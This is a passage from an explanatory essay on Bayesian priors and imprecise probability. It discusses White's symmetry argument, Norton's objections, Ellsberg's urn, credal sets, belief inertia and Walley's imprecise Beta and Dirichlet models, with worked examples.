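In 2009 the philosopher Roger White argued that the mistake in these paradoxes comes before anyone assigns a credence. He calls two propositions evidentially symmetrical for a person if her evidence supports neither more than the other. White used the example of a square of unknown size, but the argument also works for Keynes's traveller. Suppose France and Ireland are symmetrical as the man's home, and so are France and the British Isles. Then Ireland and the British Isles must be symmetrical too. That is absurd, because the British Isles also include Great Britain, which is as well supported as Ireland.

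This reasoning doesn't involve probabilities. White concludes that at least one of the judgements of symmetry was false from the start. The principle of indifference applies only when a person's evidence really is symmetrical, so the paradox doesn't refute it. Replacing precise credences with ranges doesn't help either, since the person would still have inconsistent views about her evidence.

Norton accepts that Ireland and the British Isles have equal support, a result White finds absurd. White's reaction is more plausible for anyone who knows that the British Isles contain more than Ireland and thinks the man might well come from another part of them.

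White's critics have attacked the step that combines the judgements. "Neither is better supported" can mean that the support is equal, or that there is no fact about which is greater. Only equality carries over from one pair to the next. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, even after the law firm adds €100 to its offer, though the improved offer is clearly better than the original. Similarly, France could be incomparable with both Ireland and the British Isles, while the British Isles are clearly better supported than Ireland. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also argues that White's defence of indifference principles fails.

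If some evidence is incomparable, the contradiction disappears, but so does the reason for equal credences. White's argument works against someone who gives up precise credences only because of the paradoxes and still thinks all the symmetries are real equalities. It gives little help to a forecaster who wants a prior, because she learns that one of her ways of dividing the future must be wrong but not which one.

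### Low probability and evidence against

Norton has another objection that applies even without total ignorance. If someone regards a long list of possibilities as equally plausible, she must give each a low probability because probabilities are additive. A proposition also gets a low probability when there is strong evidence against it. Norton argues that using a single distribution therefore conflates neutral evidence with disconfirming evidence.

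*The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) illustrates this with Shakespeare's *The Tempest*. A reader with little idea of the play's length might regard 20,000 word counts as equally plausible, which gives her a credence of 1/20,000 that it has exactly 16,633 words. She might have the same credence that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of *Forbidden Planet*, a 1956 film based on the play. Her evidence counts strongly against the screenplay claim, so she would be astonished to learn that it was true, but she wouldn't be at all surprised to learn that the play has 16,633 words.

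The problem also affects how much an observation supports a theory. When a person conditionalises on an observation k, her credence in a theory T changes by this factor:

p(T | k) / p(T) = p(k | T) / p(k)

A low prior probability for k makes the factor large for any theory that gave k a higher probability. For example, suppose a theory of play lengths gives equal probability to the thousand values from 16,000 to 16,999. It gives the true length a probability of 1/1,000, 20 times the reader's 1/20,000. If she initially gives the theory very little credence, finding out the length makes it nearly 20 times as credible. Norton objects that she had no view about the length, so she had no genuine low probability for the theory to improve on.

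Norton finds the same mistake in some ambitious arguments. The physicist Steven Weinberg predicted the energy density of empty space by starting with a uniform prior over the values that would allow life, then giving more weight to values that would produce more galaxies. Norton objects that existing theories leave this value open and provide no probabilities for it. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that there is only one possible world with nothing in it and infinitely many with something, so the probability that nothing exists is zero. The "doomsday argument" starts from the fact that our world has lasted t years. If we were equally likely to find ourselves in any year of its history, and had no prior preference between total lifetimes, an end right now would be ten times as likely as an end at 10t. Norton thinks the world's current age is far too little evidence for this conclusion.

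A defender of single priors can reply that a low credence doesn't mean that evidence counts against a proposition. Evidence disconfirms a proposition by lowering its probability, and nothing has lowered the probability of 16,633 words. Every other exact length is just as improbable, whereas the screenplay claim has a far more probable rival, that someone else wrote it. This difference shows up in the whole distribution, though not in the single number 1/20,000. A defender who replies this way rejects Norton's assumption that the degree of belief in a proposition must itself show whether the evidence is neutral. The reply explains well why it would be surprising to learn that the screenplay claim is true, but not that the length is 16,633 words.

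It deals less well with support for theories. If the reader had spread her credence over 200,000 lengths instead of 20,000, the theory would have gained a factor of nearly 200. A theory that gets the length roughly right deserves some credit, but the amount here depends on a range she had little basis for choosing. Benétreau-Dupin agrees with Norton about this, but thinks the problem affects only Bayesians who use a single distribution, since credal sets can meet most of Norton's conditions.

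### A hundred unknown propositions

Some credences that look modest one at a time imply strong opinions when combined. Suppose a reader has a hundred sealed envelopes, each containing a statement on a different subject. She knows nothing about any of the statements, so she gives each a credence of 1/2. If she also treats them as independent, the number of true statements is distributed like the number of heads in a hundred tosses of a fair coin. She must then be about 96% sure that between 40 and 60 of them are true, and should be willing to risk €25 to win €1 on it.

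The near-certainty comes from independence, which is a strong assumption. It also stops her learning, as with the ravens, because her credence in the next statement stays at 1/2 however many true ones she finds. Someone who knew nothing about who wrote the statements wouldn't be so sure that the earlier ones were irrelevant to the next.

She could instead use a uniform prior over the proportion of statements that are true. Her credence in each statement is still 1/2, but every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The range from 40 to 60 contains 21 of the 101 possible totals, so her credence in it is 21/101, or about 21%. This prior also lets her learn from the envelopes she opens.

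This is much more sensible, but 21% is still a definite claim about the proportion. The Jeffreys prior also gives a credence of 1/2 in each statement, but it puts the probability at about 13%. Other distributions give anything from 0 to 100%. If the reader thinks that the statements are either all true or all false, with equal credence in each, her probability that the total is between 40 and 60 must be 0%. If she is sure that exactly half are true, it must be 100%. Someone completely ignorant about the statements has no reason to prefer any of these figures, but using a single distribution commits her to one.

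### Joyce's case for imprecise credences

The philosopher James Joyce made a similar argument in 2010 about a coin from a factory that can give its coins any bias. Carr (2019) quotes the argument and replies to it in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*. With a uniform prior over the bias, the probability of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is 17/101, which is only 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Someone with this prior who was offered the same prize for either outcome would have to bet on fewer than 17 heads. Joyce doubts that anyone knows enough about the coin to say that choosing the die would be a mistake. With the Jeffreys prior, the probability would be about 27%, and the coin would be the better bet by a wide margin.

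Joyce concludes that evidence can demand imprecise credences. He thinks the set of credences for heads should include every value that, given the evidence, might be the coin's real chance of heads, which here could mean everything from 0 to 1. Adam Elga gives another example, in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see how this could justify any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste. Scott Sturgeon's general principle is that attitudes should be as sharp or as fuzzy as the evidence for them.

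Carr first replies that a credence of 0.5 in heads is not a belief that the coin's chance of heads is 0.5. Someone with that credence can say that she has no idea what the chance is, and even that it probably isn't 0.5. For Carr, having a credence that is not close to 0 or 1 is already a way of withholding judgement. Carr seems right to reject the premise that anyone with a precise credence is claiming knowledge about the coin. The gambler, for example, based her credence of 0.5 for the second coin on three possible chances, and she wasn't sure of any of them.

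### What resilience can show

If a precise credence can rest on either a lot of evidence or almost none, a single distribution needs some way to show the difference. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed resilience, which is how stable a credence stays under new evidence. The gambler's credences about her two coins differed in resilience because three heads in a row raised her credence in heads for the second coin but left it at 0.5 for the fair one.

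This answers the objection that precise credences can't represent the weight of evidence. Carr adds that a distribution over chances can contain more information than a range. For the factory coin, the person's distribution shows whether she thinks extreme biases are less likely than moderate ones, which the range from 0 to 1 doesn't show.

However, Joyce objects to this extra information. To say how resilient her credence is, a forecaster needs a precise distribution over the coin's possible biases. A uniform prior moves her credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.67 after one head, and the Jeffreys prior moves it to 0.75. Joyce complains that precise credences commit people to "very specific inductive policies" that their evidence doesn't justify. Saying how resilient her credence is describes such a policy, but doesn't give her a reason to choose it.

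Many people would rather bet on a coin they know is fair than on one whose bias they don't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that resilience can describe the difference between the coins but can't justify this preference in the standard theory, because a single bet on either coin has the same expected value. A theory could value resilient bets more, but it would then depart from the standard theory as much as imprecise probability does. This limit matters only if the preference is reasonable, which defenders of single distributions can deny.

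### Whether unclear evidence demands an unclear belief

Carr suggests that people with unclear evidence should have precise credences but be uncertain which credences their evidence supports. Someone who is asked Joyce's question about the coin and the die can then answer that she doesn't know whether betting on the die would be a mistake. But on the simplest version of Carr's view, she should still act on her actual credence and bet on the coin.

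Carr also argues that if the evidence from the stranger's bag is too vague to support a credence of exactly 0.5, it is also too vague to support a range of exactly 0.2 to 0.8 over a range of 0.2 to 0.80001. Using 0 to 1 whenever the chances are unknown would avoid this problem, but would make nearly all of a person's uncertain credences completely uninformative. Another option is to give some probabilities in the range more weight than others. Carr thinks these weights would just be the person's credences about what her evidence supports, which brings back a precise view. This is a strong objection to the claim that only precise credences are arbitrary, but it is less effective against someone who uses a range only because it involves fewer commitments than a point.

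Finally, Carr questions the step from unclear evidence to unclear belief. Suppose someone promises a lecturer £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers, and the lecturer turns up in a borderline pair. It may be indeterminate whether the promise requires payment, but that doesn't create an obligation to pay in some indeterminate way. Similarly, it may be indeterminate which precise credence the evidence requires, without the evidence requiring an imprecise one. The comparison shows that Joyce's conclusion needs a further premise, such as Sturgeon's principle that attitudes must match the evidence in character, but it doesn't show the forecaster which precise credence to adopt. Carr accepts this, because a theory on which people should withhold judgement about which credences are rational can't also specify which ones to adopt.

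## Representing belief by a set of probabilities

A forecaster who doubts that any single probability distribution is neutral can use a set of them instead. This set, called her credal set, contains every distribution she thinks her evidence allows. When she learns something, she conditionalises each distribution on it separately, as the haulage firm did with its priors from 0.15 to 0.5.

### Lower and upper probability

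The lower probability of a proposition is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. If there is no smallest or largest value, the bounds are the limits the values approach. For the haulage firm, a treaty has a lower probability of 0.15 and an upper probability of 0.5.

Each distribution's probabilities for "treaty" and "no treaty" add up to 1, so "no treaty" ranges from 0.5 to 0.85. In general:

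upper probability of X = 1 − lower probability of not-X

Because of this duality, a complete list of lower probabilities also determines all the upper ones.

The lower probabilities of a proposition and its negation can add up to less than 1, which can't happen with a single distribution. For the treaty they add up to 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to treat the missing 0.35 as the degree to which the evidence supports neither the proposition nor its negation. But the missing amount is the width of the range, and a wide range doesn't always mean that there is little evidence. Conflicting evidence would also justify a wide range. For example, two equally reliable witnesses might disagree about which way a coin is biased.

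Lower and upper probabilities can also be interpreted as betting prices. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti assumed that a person has one fair price for any bet, at which she would be willing to buy or sell it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains how the statistician C. A. B. Smith dropped this assumption in 1961. Suppose a ticket pays €100 if there is a treaty. A forecaster with the haulage firm's credal set will buy the ticket for up to €15 and sell one for €50 or more. Between those prices she can decline to trade. A forecaster with a precise credence of 0.3 values the ticket at €30, so at any price she is willing to buy it, sell it, or both.

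De Finetti showed that if a person's fair prices meet basic consistency conditions, such as never accepting a bet certain to lose, those prices must match a single probability distribution. When buying and selling prices can differ, similar conditions require the buying prices to be the lower bounds of a set of distributions. But these prices don't always determine the set, because different sets can have the same bounds.

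Ranges also leave out how propositions are connected. Suppose "a treaty by June" has a range of 0.05 to 0.3 and "a treaty this year" has a range of 0.15 to 0.5. Every distribution in the set makes a treaty this year at least as likely as a treaty by June, but the ranges alone don't show this because they overlap. Supporters of imprecise probability therefore usually represent a belief state by the whole set and treat the ranges as summaries.

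A forecaster can have precise credences in two events but only a range for both happening, if she doesn't know how the events are related. Suppose two parliaments must both ratify the treaty, and her credence is 0.6 that one will and 0.7 that the other will. If she doesn't know how the votes are related, her credence that both will ratify could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. It is 0.6 if the more reluctant parliament will ratify only if the other does, and 0.3 if at least one of them is certain to ratify. Assuming that the votes are independent gives 0.42, which is just above the haulage firm's break-even point of 0.4, so the firm would build depots because of an assumption it had no evidence for.

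### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for sets of probabilities comes from two choices between bets that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. A person first chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
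|---|---|---|---|
| I | €100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | €100 | 0 |
| III | €100 | 0 | €100 |
| IV | 0 | €100 | €100 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. In both cases, they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, 1/3 for bet I and 2/3 for bet IV.

No single distribution fits both preferences. Let r, b and y be a person's credences in red, blue and yellow. If she maximises expected value and prefers I to II, then r > b. If she also prefers IV to III, then b + y > r + y, so b > r, which contradicts the first inequality. The proof works however much she values €100, provided she would rather win it than not.

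A credal set for the urn gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue any probability from 0 to 2/3, with the rest going to yellow. Bet I is then worth €33 and bet IV €67, while bet II is worth between €0 and €67 and bet III between €33 and €100. Someone who cares about the worst case will choose I and IV. The set alone doesn't require these choices, because II is worth more than I under some of its distributions and III is worth more than IV under others. Choosing between the bets therefore also requires a decision rule.

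The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many experiments have found Ellsberg's pattern, although some suggest that it is rarer than people usually think. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have argued that the pattern doesn't require imprecise credences. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet often has an advantage, so people may suspect that the organiser has rigged the urn. A person who expects few blue balls when blue wins and few yellow balls when yellow wins can have precise credences that change with the bets on offer. She might give blue a credence of 0.2 when choosing between I and II, and yellow a credence of 0.2 when choosing between III and IV. She would then give bet I a 0.33 chance of winning and bet II a 0.2 chance, and she would give bet IV a 0.67 chance and bet III a 0.53 chance.

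The organiser can remove this suspicion by filling the urn before the person chooses between blue and yellow. She can then choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives her exactly a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the mixture. She no longer has a good reason to prefer red, whether she was worried about cheating or about the unknown proportion. Ellsberg's urn is therefore good evidence that many people treat unknown chances differently from known ones, but weaker evidence that they should.

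### Unclear beliefs and unclear reports

The philosopher Katie Steele points out that a set of probabilities explains Ellsberg's choices only if the person's belief is indeterminate. Someone who had a precise credence in blue but couldn't tell what it was would still maximise expected value under some distribution in the set, but Ellsberg's choices don't do so under any distribution.

This distinction goes back to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who used "imprecise" for a precise credence that someone can't report exactly and "indeterminate" for a credence that isn't precise in the first place. Most later writers use "imprecise probability" for both. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) compares the two cases to weighing a marble on poor scales and weighing a cloud. We can suppose the marble has an exact mass that the scales fail to show. Even perfect equipment couldn't give an exact mass for the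 cloud, because the cloud has no exact boundary.

Lyon also gives you five seconds to say how confident you are that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will give exactly 425 heads. Most people could only say something like "less than 1%". The correct probability is about 1 in 3 million, and anyone with the formula and more time could work it out. The range comes from a lack of time, so it isn't evidence that the ideal answer is a range.

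People often argue for sets of probabilities by pointing out how hard it is to name an exact credence. Lassiter (2020), in *Representing credal imprecision*, replies that people can't report many features of their own minds. Few speakers could say how many relative clauses were in their last sentence, though they produced them easily. This is a good reply to the argument from introspection, but it doesn't affect Joyce's argument, which is about what the evidence supports.

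A credal range is also different from a confidence interval. If 30 of 100 comparable talks ended in a treaty, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 0.21 to 0.39. The 95% means that if statisticians repeated the method on many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A credal range of 0.21 to 0.39 has no such guarantee. It describes a belief about one treaty, and there need not be a true rate for it to contain. A forecaster with no past cases can still have a credal range, even though she can't calculate a confidence interval.

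### Distributions over distributions

Some people treat a credal set as a list of candidates and then ask how likely each candidate is to be the right one. This adds a second-order distribution, which gives a weight to each distribution in the set. To get a probability for X, one multiplies each distribution's probability for X by that distribution's weight, and adds up the results:

p*(X) = w₁p₁(X) + w₂p₂(X) + … + wₙpₙ(X)

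The weighted average is a single probability. Ellsberg's urn could hold any number of blue balls from 0 to 60. If each number gets equal weight, the average is 30, so the probability of drawing blue is 30/90, the same as for red. Bets I and II then have the same expected value, and so do bets III and IV. Unequal weights can favour one bet in each pair but can't produce Ellsberg's pattern, because p* is still an ordinary probability distribution and the earlier proof applies to it.

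The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that someone who uses only p* to make decisions doesn't really have imprecise credences. Using the weights in some other way to allow Ellsberg's choices would depart from the standard theory, as would valuing resilient bets more.

Averaging can also introduce opinions that nobody in the set holds. Suppose one adviser gives each of two parliaments a 1/3 chance of ratifying, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both treat the votes as independent. The average is 1/2 for each parliament and 5/18 for both ratifying, which is more than the 1/4 that independence would imply. A forecaster who adopts the average therefore thinks that one ratification makes the other more likely, which neither adviser believes. This makes sense if she is trying to work out which adviser is right, since a ratification is evidence for the more optimistic one. But the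 average doesn't preserve the advisers' shared view that the votes are independent.

Lassiter argues that second-order distributions can do most of what people want sets of probabilities to do. A forecaster might know from often watching two football teams that they are evenly matched, but know nothing about the teams in another match. The forecast is 0.5 for both matches but rests on very different amounts of evidence, as with the gambler's two coins.

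Lassiter's alternative is a hierarchical model, in which some of the probabilities depend on other quantities that are uncertain. In the model, each team has an unknown skill, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its performance varies around its skill with a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the team that performs better wins. When you know nothing about the teams, each has a 0.5 chance of winning, but the difference in their performance could easily be large. If each team has won 15 of their last 30 meetings, the forecast is still 0.5, but the difference is now likely to be close to zero.

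The model also explains why one credence is more resilient than the other. Even someone who has never heard of the two teams knows that teams differ in skill and that better teams usually win. Lassiter thinks that beliefs normally have this kind of structure and that the final 0.5 has no special status within it.

Like resilience, the hierarchical model can represent a difference in evidence but can't explain Ellsberg's choices under standard decision theory. Lassiter accepts this, but doubts that supporters of sets of probabilities have a satisfactory decision theory of their own. The hierarchical model also needs a starting distribution for skill. In football, this can be estimated from thousands of past matches. A forecaster without a base rate has to choose the top-level distribution some other way, so she still has to solve the problem of choosing a prior, only one level up. Lassiter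 replies that some arbitrary choices are acceptable because no method of learning works without assumptions.

### Small improvements

Sets of probabilities also allow two options to be incomparable, like the careers in law and music. The philosopher Mark Kaplan calls this indecision and distinguishes it from indifference, which is judging the options equal.

A small improvement to one option can show whether a forecaster judges two options equal or is unable to rank them. Suppose she can have either a ticket that pays €100 if there is a treaty or one that pays €100 if someone draws a red ball from Ellsberg's urn. If her probabilities for a treaty range from 0.15 to 0.5, the treaty ticket is worth between €15 and €50, and the red ticket is worth €33.33. If she had judged the tickets equal, adding €1 in cash to the treaty ticket would make her prefer it. But the improved ticket is worth between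 €16 and €51, so it is still better than the red ticket under some of her distributions and worse under others. It would be better under all of them only if the added cash were more than €18.33.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that indifference and incomparability lead to different behaviour. If a person is indifferent between two options, adding a small bonus to one will lead her to choose it, but if she finds them incomparable, the bonus may not settle her choice. This answers the objection that incomparability makes no difference to behaviour because a person always has to choose something, and her choice shows what she prefers.

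The test is less conclusive in practice. Someone with a precise credence might also hesitate after getting the extra €1, because she can't tell whether her credence in a treaty is 0.31 or 0.36. Hesitation therefore doesn't show which of Levi's two conditions she is in.

### Norton's negation test

Sets of distributions avoid several of the commitments that made single distributions look biased. The single priors put the probability that between 40 and 60 of the 100 statements are true at 13%, 21% or 96%, whereas the vacuous credal set, which contains every distribution, gives a range of 0% to 100%. The vacuous set meets both of Chandler's conditions for suspending judgement. It treats ranges of equal size alike, and switching from a quantity to its inverse leaves it unchanged.

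A set of probabilities can also represent ignorance about Keynes's traveller. The probabilities of France, Ireland and the British Isles each range from 0 to 1 across the set, so all three have the same range, as Norton's argument requires. Every distribution in the set still makes the British Isles at least as likely as Ireland, because Ireland is part of the British Isles.

Norton still rejects sets. *Disbelief as the Dual of Belief* (Norton, 2007) turns the idea behind the code books into a test: swapping every uncertain proposition with its negation should leave a completely ignorant person's state of belief unchanged. When the test is applied to a set, each distribution in it is changed so that every proposition gets the probability its negation had before. If one distribution gives France 0.5, Ireland 0.3 and Great Britain 0.2, the swap changes these to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up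 to 2. With three possibilities, the new total is always 2, because it is 3 minus the original total of 1. The results aren't probability distributions, so they can't belong to the original set. Every set therefore fails the test, including convex sets, which contain all the weighted averages of their members.

Norton considers adding the swapped functions to the set so that it passes the test. But the swapped functions measure disbelief, so the set would mix measures of belief and disbelief. A second problem is that many different sets would pass, although complete ignorance seems to be a single state.

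Norton has two broader objections. One is that a set represents uncertainty about which distribution is right, whereas ignorance is not knowing what will happen. The other is that a person can be ignorant about one proposition whatever she thinks about others, so the representation of her ignorance should be self-contained too. But in a set, the value one distribution gives to a proposition makes sense only alongside the values the other distributions give.

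Norton claims that representing a person's belief by a set of distributions turns ignorance into uncertainty about which distribution is right. Benétreau-Dupin replies that the person need not hold every distribution in the set. On the committee interpretation, each distribution is a committee member, and she believes only what all the members agree on. If they disagree about whether a treaty is more likely than not, she has no view on that question. This seems a good answer to Norton.

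Benétreau-Dupin also proposes a weaker negation test. If a distribution in the set gives an uncertain proposition probability p, some distribution in the set must give it 1 − p. Suppose one distribution gives France 0.5, Ireland 0.3 and Great Britain 0.2. The set must then include a distribution that gives France 0.5, one that gives Ireland 0.7, and one that gives Great Britain 0.8. Norton requires a single function to give all three values, which no probability distribution can do. Benétreau-Dupin allows a different distribution for each, so the vacuous set passes.

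The weaker test detects only whether a set treats a proposition and its negation alike, which is just part of what ignorance involves. As Benétreau-Dupin points out, a set that gives a proposition only the values 0.49 and 0.51 passes, while one that gives it only 0.1 and 0.8 fails. A single credence of 0.5 in heads also passes, even when the coin is known to be fair.

Benétreau-Dupin's example of near-ignorance is more useful. It has three distributions over three possibilities:

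| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

No possibility is more likely than another under all three distributions, and A is more likely than not under some but not all of them. A uniform distribution also treats A, B and C equally, but it gives A a probability of only 1/3, which makes A less likely than not. This led Norton to say that single distributions confuse neutral evidence with evidence against.

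All three distributions make "A or B" more likely than A alone, which Norton's account of complete ignorance rules out. Benétreau-Dupin drops Norton's full negation test, arguing that it is too demanding because nobody has explained how someone in Norton's state of ignorance could learn from evidence. Failing the test matters little for a forecaster, who is rarely completely ignorant. The set in the table is more neutral than a uniform distribution about whether each possibility is more likely than not, but someone still had to choose the values 0.90 and 0.05.

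### Arbitrary endpoints

If choosing exactly 0.3 as your probability is arbitrary, choosing exactly 0.15 and 0.5 as the ends of a range seems to require two arbitrary choices. Carr raised a version of this objection, and Rinard (2017) develops it most fully in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*. For example, if the proposition is that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow, it is hard to see why the top of your range should be 0.0001 instead of 0.00009 or 0.000121.

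Rinard compares this to the vagueness of words such as "tall". In a series of coins whose chances of heads run from 0 to 1, you are clearly more confident that the coin with a 0.8 chance will land heads than that you will find the clover, and clearly not more confident that the coin with a 0 chance will. Somewhere between those coins it becomes unclear whether you are more confident, but not at any exact point. A precise credence puts a sharp boundary there. A range adds a zone of unclear cases, but that zone also has sharp boundaries. Adding borderline cases of borderline cases, or degrees of truth, only moves the sharp boundary somewhere else.

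The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a related worry that if one number is too precise, so is one set, and perhaps we need a set of sets. Williamson argues that it is best to stop at a single probability. The encyclopedia answers that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose, as it does in physics. Someone calculating the path of a cannonball can ignore the moon, while someone predicting tides can't, but neither needs to include Venus. This answer justifies using sets for some problems and single numbers for others, so it gives no general reason to prefer sets.

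Another answer is that ranges are simplified descriptions of vague beliefs. Lyon quotes the philosopher David Christensen's comparison with Lake Champlain. A map can give exact latitudes for the lake's northern and southern limits. The shores aren't that exact, but the two latitudes describe the lake much more accurately than a single latitude in the middle would. Patrick Maher objected that some beliefs are far vaguer than the edge of a lake, such as the belief that there is intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy. He prefers a single number because it is simpler. Lyon agrees that very vague beliefs are a problem for ranges, but suggests a more detailed model in which a probability can belong to the set to some degree.

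Rinard keeps ranges but interprets them differently, so that a range is accurate if your confidence clearly doesn't fall outside it. For the clover, 0 to 0.7 is accurate, and so is 0 to 0.5, which is more informative. There doesn't have to be a narrowest accurate range, so nobody has to defend an exact endpoint. The haulage firm would only need to find some accurate range that lies entirely above 0.4. But no range then describes a person's belief completely, and Rinard accepts that avoiding every sharp boundary would also require changes to classical logic.

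Defenders of sets can also separate two kinds of arbitrariness. A forecaster torn between reasons for 0.2 and reasons for 0.45 has to weigh them against each other to reach 0.3, and she may have no basis for the weights. Writing her range as 0.15 to 0.5 instead of 0.14 to 0.51 is arbitrary in a milder way, since it only puts exact limits on a vague judgement. On this view, having to choose the limits arbitrarily doesn't justify choosing the weights arbitrarily too.

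This is a reasonable defence when small changes to the endpoints don't matter. It is weaker if the forecaster excluded probabilities below 0.15 by weighing reasons that she found just as hard to compare. The endpoints can also determine what she should do. The haulage firm's lowest prior, 0.15, ended just above the break-even point after the news from the two leaders. A prior of 0.14 would have ended at 0.39, just below it, so if the firm had started its range there, building would have been better under some of its distributions and worse under others.

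## How a set of probabilities learns from evidence

The news about the two leaders raised every probability in the haulage firm's set, moving its range for a treaty from 0.15–0.5 to 0.41–0.80. The new range is slightly wider than the old one, but further news can narrow it. A second such report, four times as likely if a treaty is coming as if one isn't, would move the range to 0.74–0.94, and a third would move it to 0.92–0.98.

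The firm learns by updating each of its priors separately on the evidence. Conditionalisation moves credence within each distribution towards the possibilities that made the evidence likely, but it doesn't favour the distributions that gave the evidence a higher probability. On the standard rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a distribution drops out only if it gave the evidence a probability of zero. One that gave it a probability of one in a million stays in the set and counts as much as one that gave it a high probability.

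### Belief inertia

A set of probabilities can fail to learn from evidence. Each distribution in the gambler's set for her second coin assigns probability 1 to one bias (1/4, 1/2 or 3/4), so no tosses can change the probability it gives to heads on the next toss. If the coin lands heads 750 times in 1,000, her range for heads on the next toss is still 0.25 to 0.75. If she had started with a single prior that gave each bias a probability of 1/3, she would by then be almost certain that the chance of heads was 3/4.

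This failure of a range to narrow, however much evidence arrives, is called belief inertia. Adding distributions that are unsure of the bias doesn't cure it. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, and the set contains every way of dividing credence between them. Conditionalisation multiplies each distribution's odds on the first hypothesis by the same number, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. If that number is 99, a credence of 0.5 rises to 0.99, but 0.01 rises only to 0.5, and 0.0001 only to about 0.01. Every final credence between 0 and 1 can be reached from some starting credence, so the range is still 0 to 1.

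The same happens if a forecaster's set for an unknown chance contains every Beta prior, with any positive numbers *a* and *b* of virtual successes and failures. After k successes in n trials, each prior gives the next trial a probability of (k + a)/(n + a + b). Choose any target x between 0 and 1. Setting the formula equal to x and solving for b gives:

b = a(1 − x)/x + k/x − n

For any record of successes and failures, b is positive if a is large enough, so some prior in the set gives success a probability of exactly x after updating. For example, after ten failures in ten trials, the prior with 99 virtual successes and one virtual failure still gives success a probability of 99/110, or 0.9.

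Any one of these priors would eventually converge on the true chance when updated, but the set as a whole never does, because for every record it contains priors so strong that the record barely changes them.

Joyce considered, but didn't endorse, leaving out the most biased priors. The set's initial range might then be 0.2 to 0.8, and every prior would give some credence to every interval of possible chances. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves that evidence still wouldn't narrow the range. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a prior with a mean of 0.79 and a strength of 100,000 virtual tosses falls only to 0.787, and stronger priors move even less, so the set still covers everything from 0.2 to 0.8. A thousand heads in a row would widen the range to 0.2 to 1, because the weakest priors would move almost to 1 while the strongest hardly moved.

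Vallinder suggests that the set could learn if one limited the ratio of virtual heads to virtual tails. This seems to be a mistake, because limiting the ratio limits only the prior mean and still allows priors with any number of virtual tosses. To make learning possible, one has to limit the total number of virtual tosses.

### Walley's imprecise Beta model

The statistician Peter Walley's model does this by giving every prior in the set the same strength. His *Inferences from Multinomial Data* introduced the general version, using the example of predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag with unknown contents. The version for trials with two outcomes is the imprecise Beta model.

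To derive it, write the virtual successes as a = st and the virtual failures as b = s(1 − t). Then s is the total prior strength and t is the prior mean, the probability of success before any trials. The forecaster fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. After k successes in n trials, the prior with mean t gives:

probability that the next trial succeeds = (k + st) / (n + s)

This rises steadily with t, so its limits come from letting t approach 0 and 1:

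lower probability = k / (n + s)

upper probability = (k + s) / (n + s)

Before any trials, the range is 0 to 1, as it was when the set contained every Beta prior. But after n trials its width is s/(n + s), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The raw frequency k/n is always inside the range.

| Record so far | Range at s = 1 | Range at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 successes in 3 trials | 0.75 to 1 | 0.60 to 1 |
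| 0 successes in 10 trials | 0 to 0.091 | 0 to 0.167 |
| 0 successes in 100 trials | 0 to 0.0099 | 0 to 0.0196 |
| 30 successes in 100 trials | 0.297 to 0.307 | 0.294 to 0.314 |

After ten trials without success, the upper probability is 1/11 at s = 1 and 2/12 at s = 2. The midpoints of the two ranges are 0.045 and 0.083, the same as the estimates from the Jeffreys prior and Laplace's rule. Those two priors have strengths of 1 and 2, respectively, and a mean of 1/2.

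The general version is called the imprecise Dirichlet model, after the distributions that extend the Beta family to more than two outcomes. It also avoids a problem with the principle of indifference, which gives different probabilities depending on how the outcomes are listed. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, describes six draws from Walley's bag: blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. If a forecaster extends Laplace's rule by adding one virtual marble of each colour, her probability that the next marble is red is 2/8 if she lists the colours as "red" and "not red", 2/9 if she lists red, blue and green, and 2/17 if she lists eleven colours. Walley's set contains every way of dividing s virtual marbles among the colours. At s = 2, the range for red is 1/8 to 3/8, however many colours she lists.

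### What the choice of s assumes

The prior strength s sets how fast the forecaster learns. It equals the number of trials needed to halve the width of her initial range. If s is close to 0, one success makes her almost certain of another, and if s is very large, she hardly learns.

Bernard recommends setting s to 1 or 2, but describes the choice as unsettled. The main argument for these values is that they make the ranges wide enough to cover the answers other respectable methods give. With two outcomes, for instance, the range at s = 1 matches the limits a standard frequentist method gives for the next trial. A value of 2 suits some problems with many categories better, because the range then covers more of the reasonable Bayesian priors.

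These are sensible reasons for a statistician who wants a default, but they don't come from the forecaster's evidence. Someone who chose a set of probabilities to avoid unsupported assumptions has therefore still made one. Joyce's complaint that a precise prior commits people to a specific policy for learning also applies to Walley's set, whose priors start from different probabilities but all give the same weight to each new trial.

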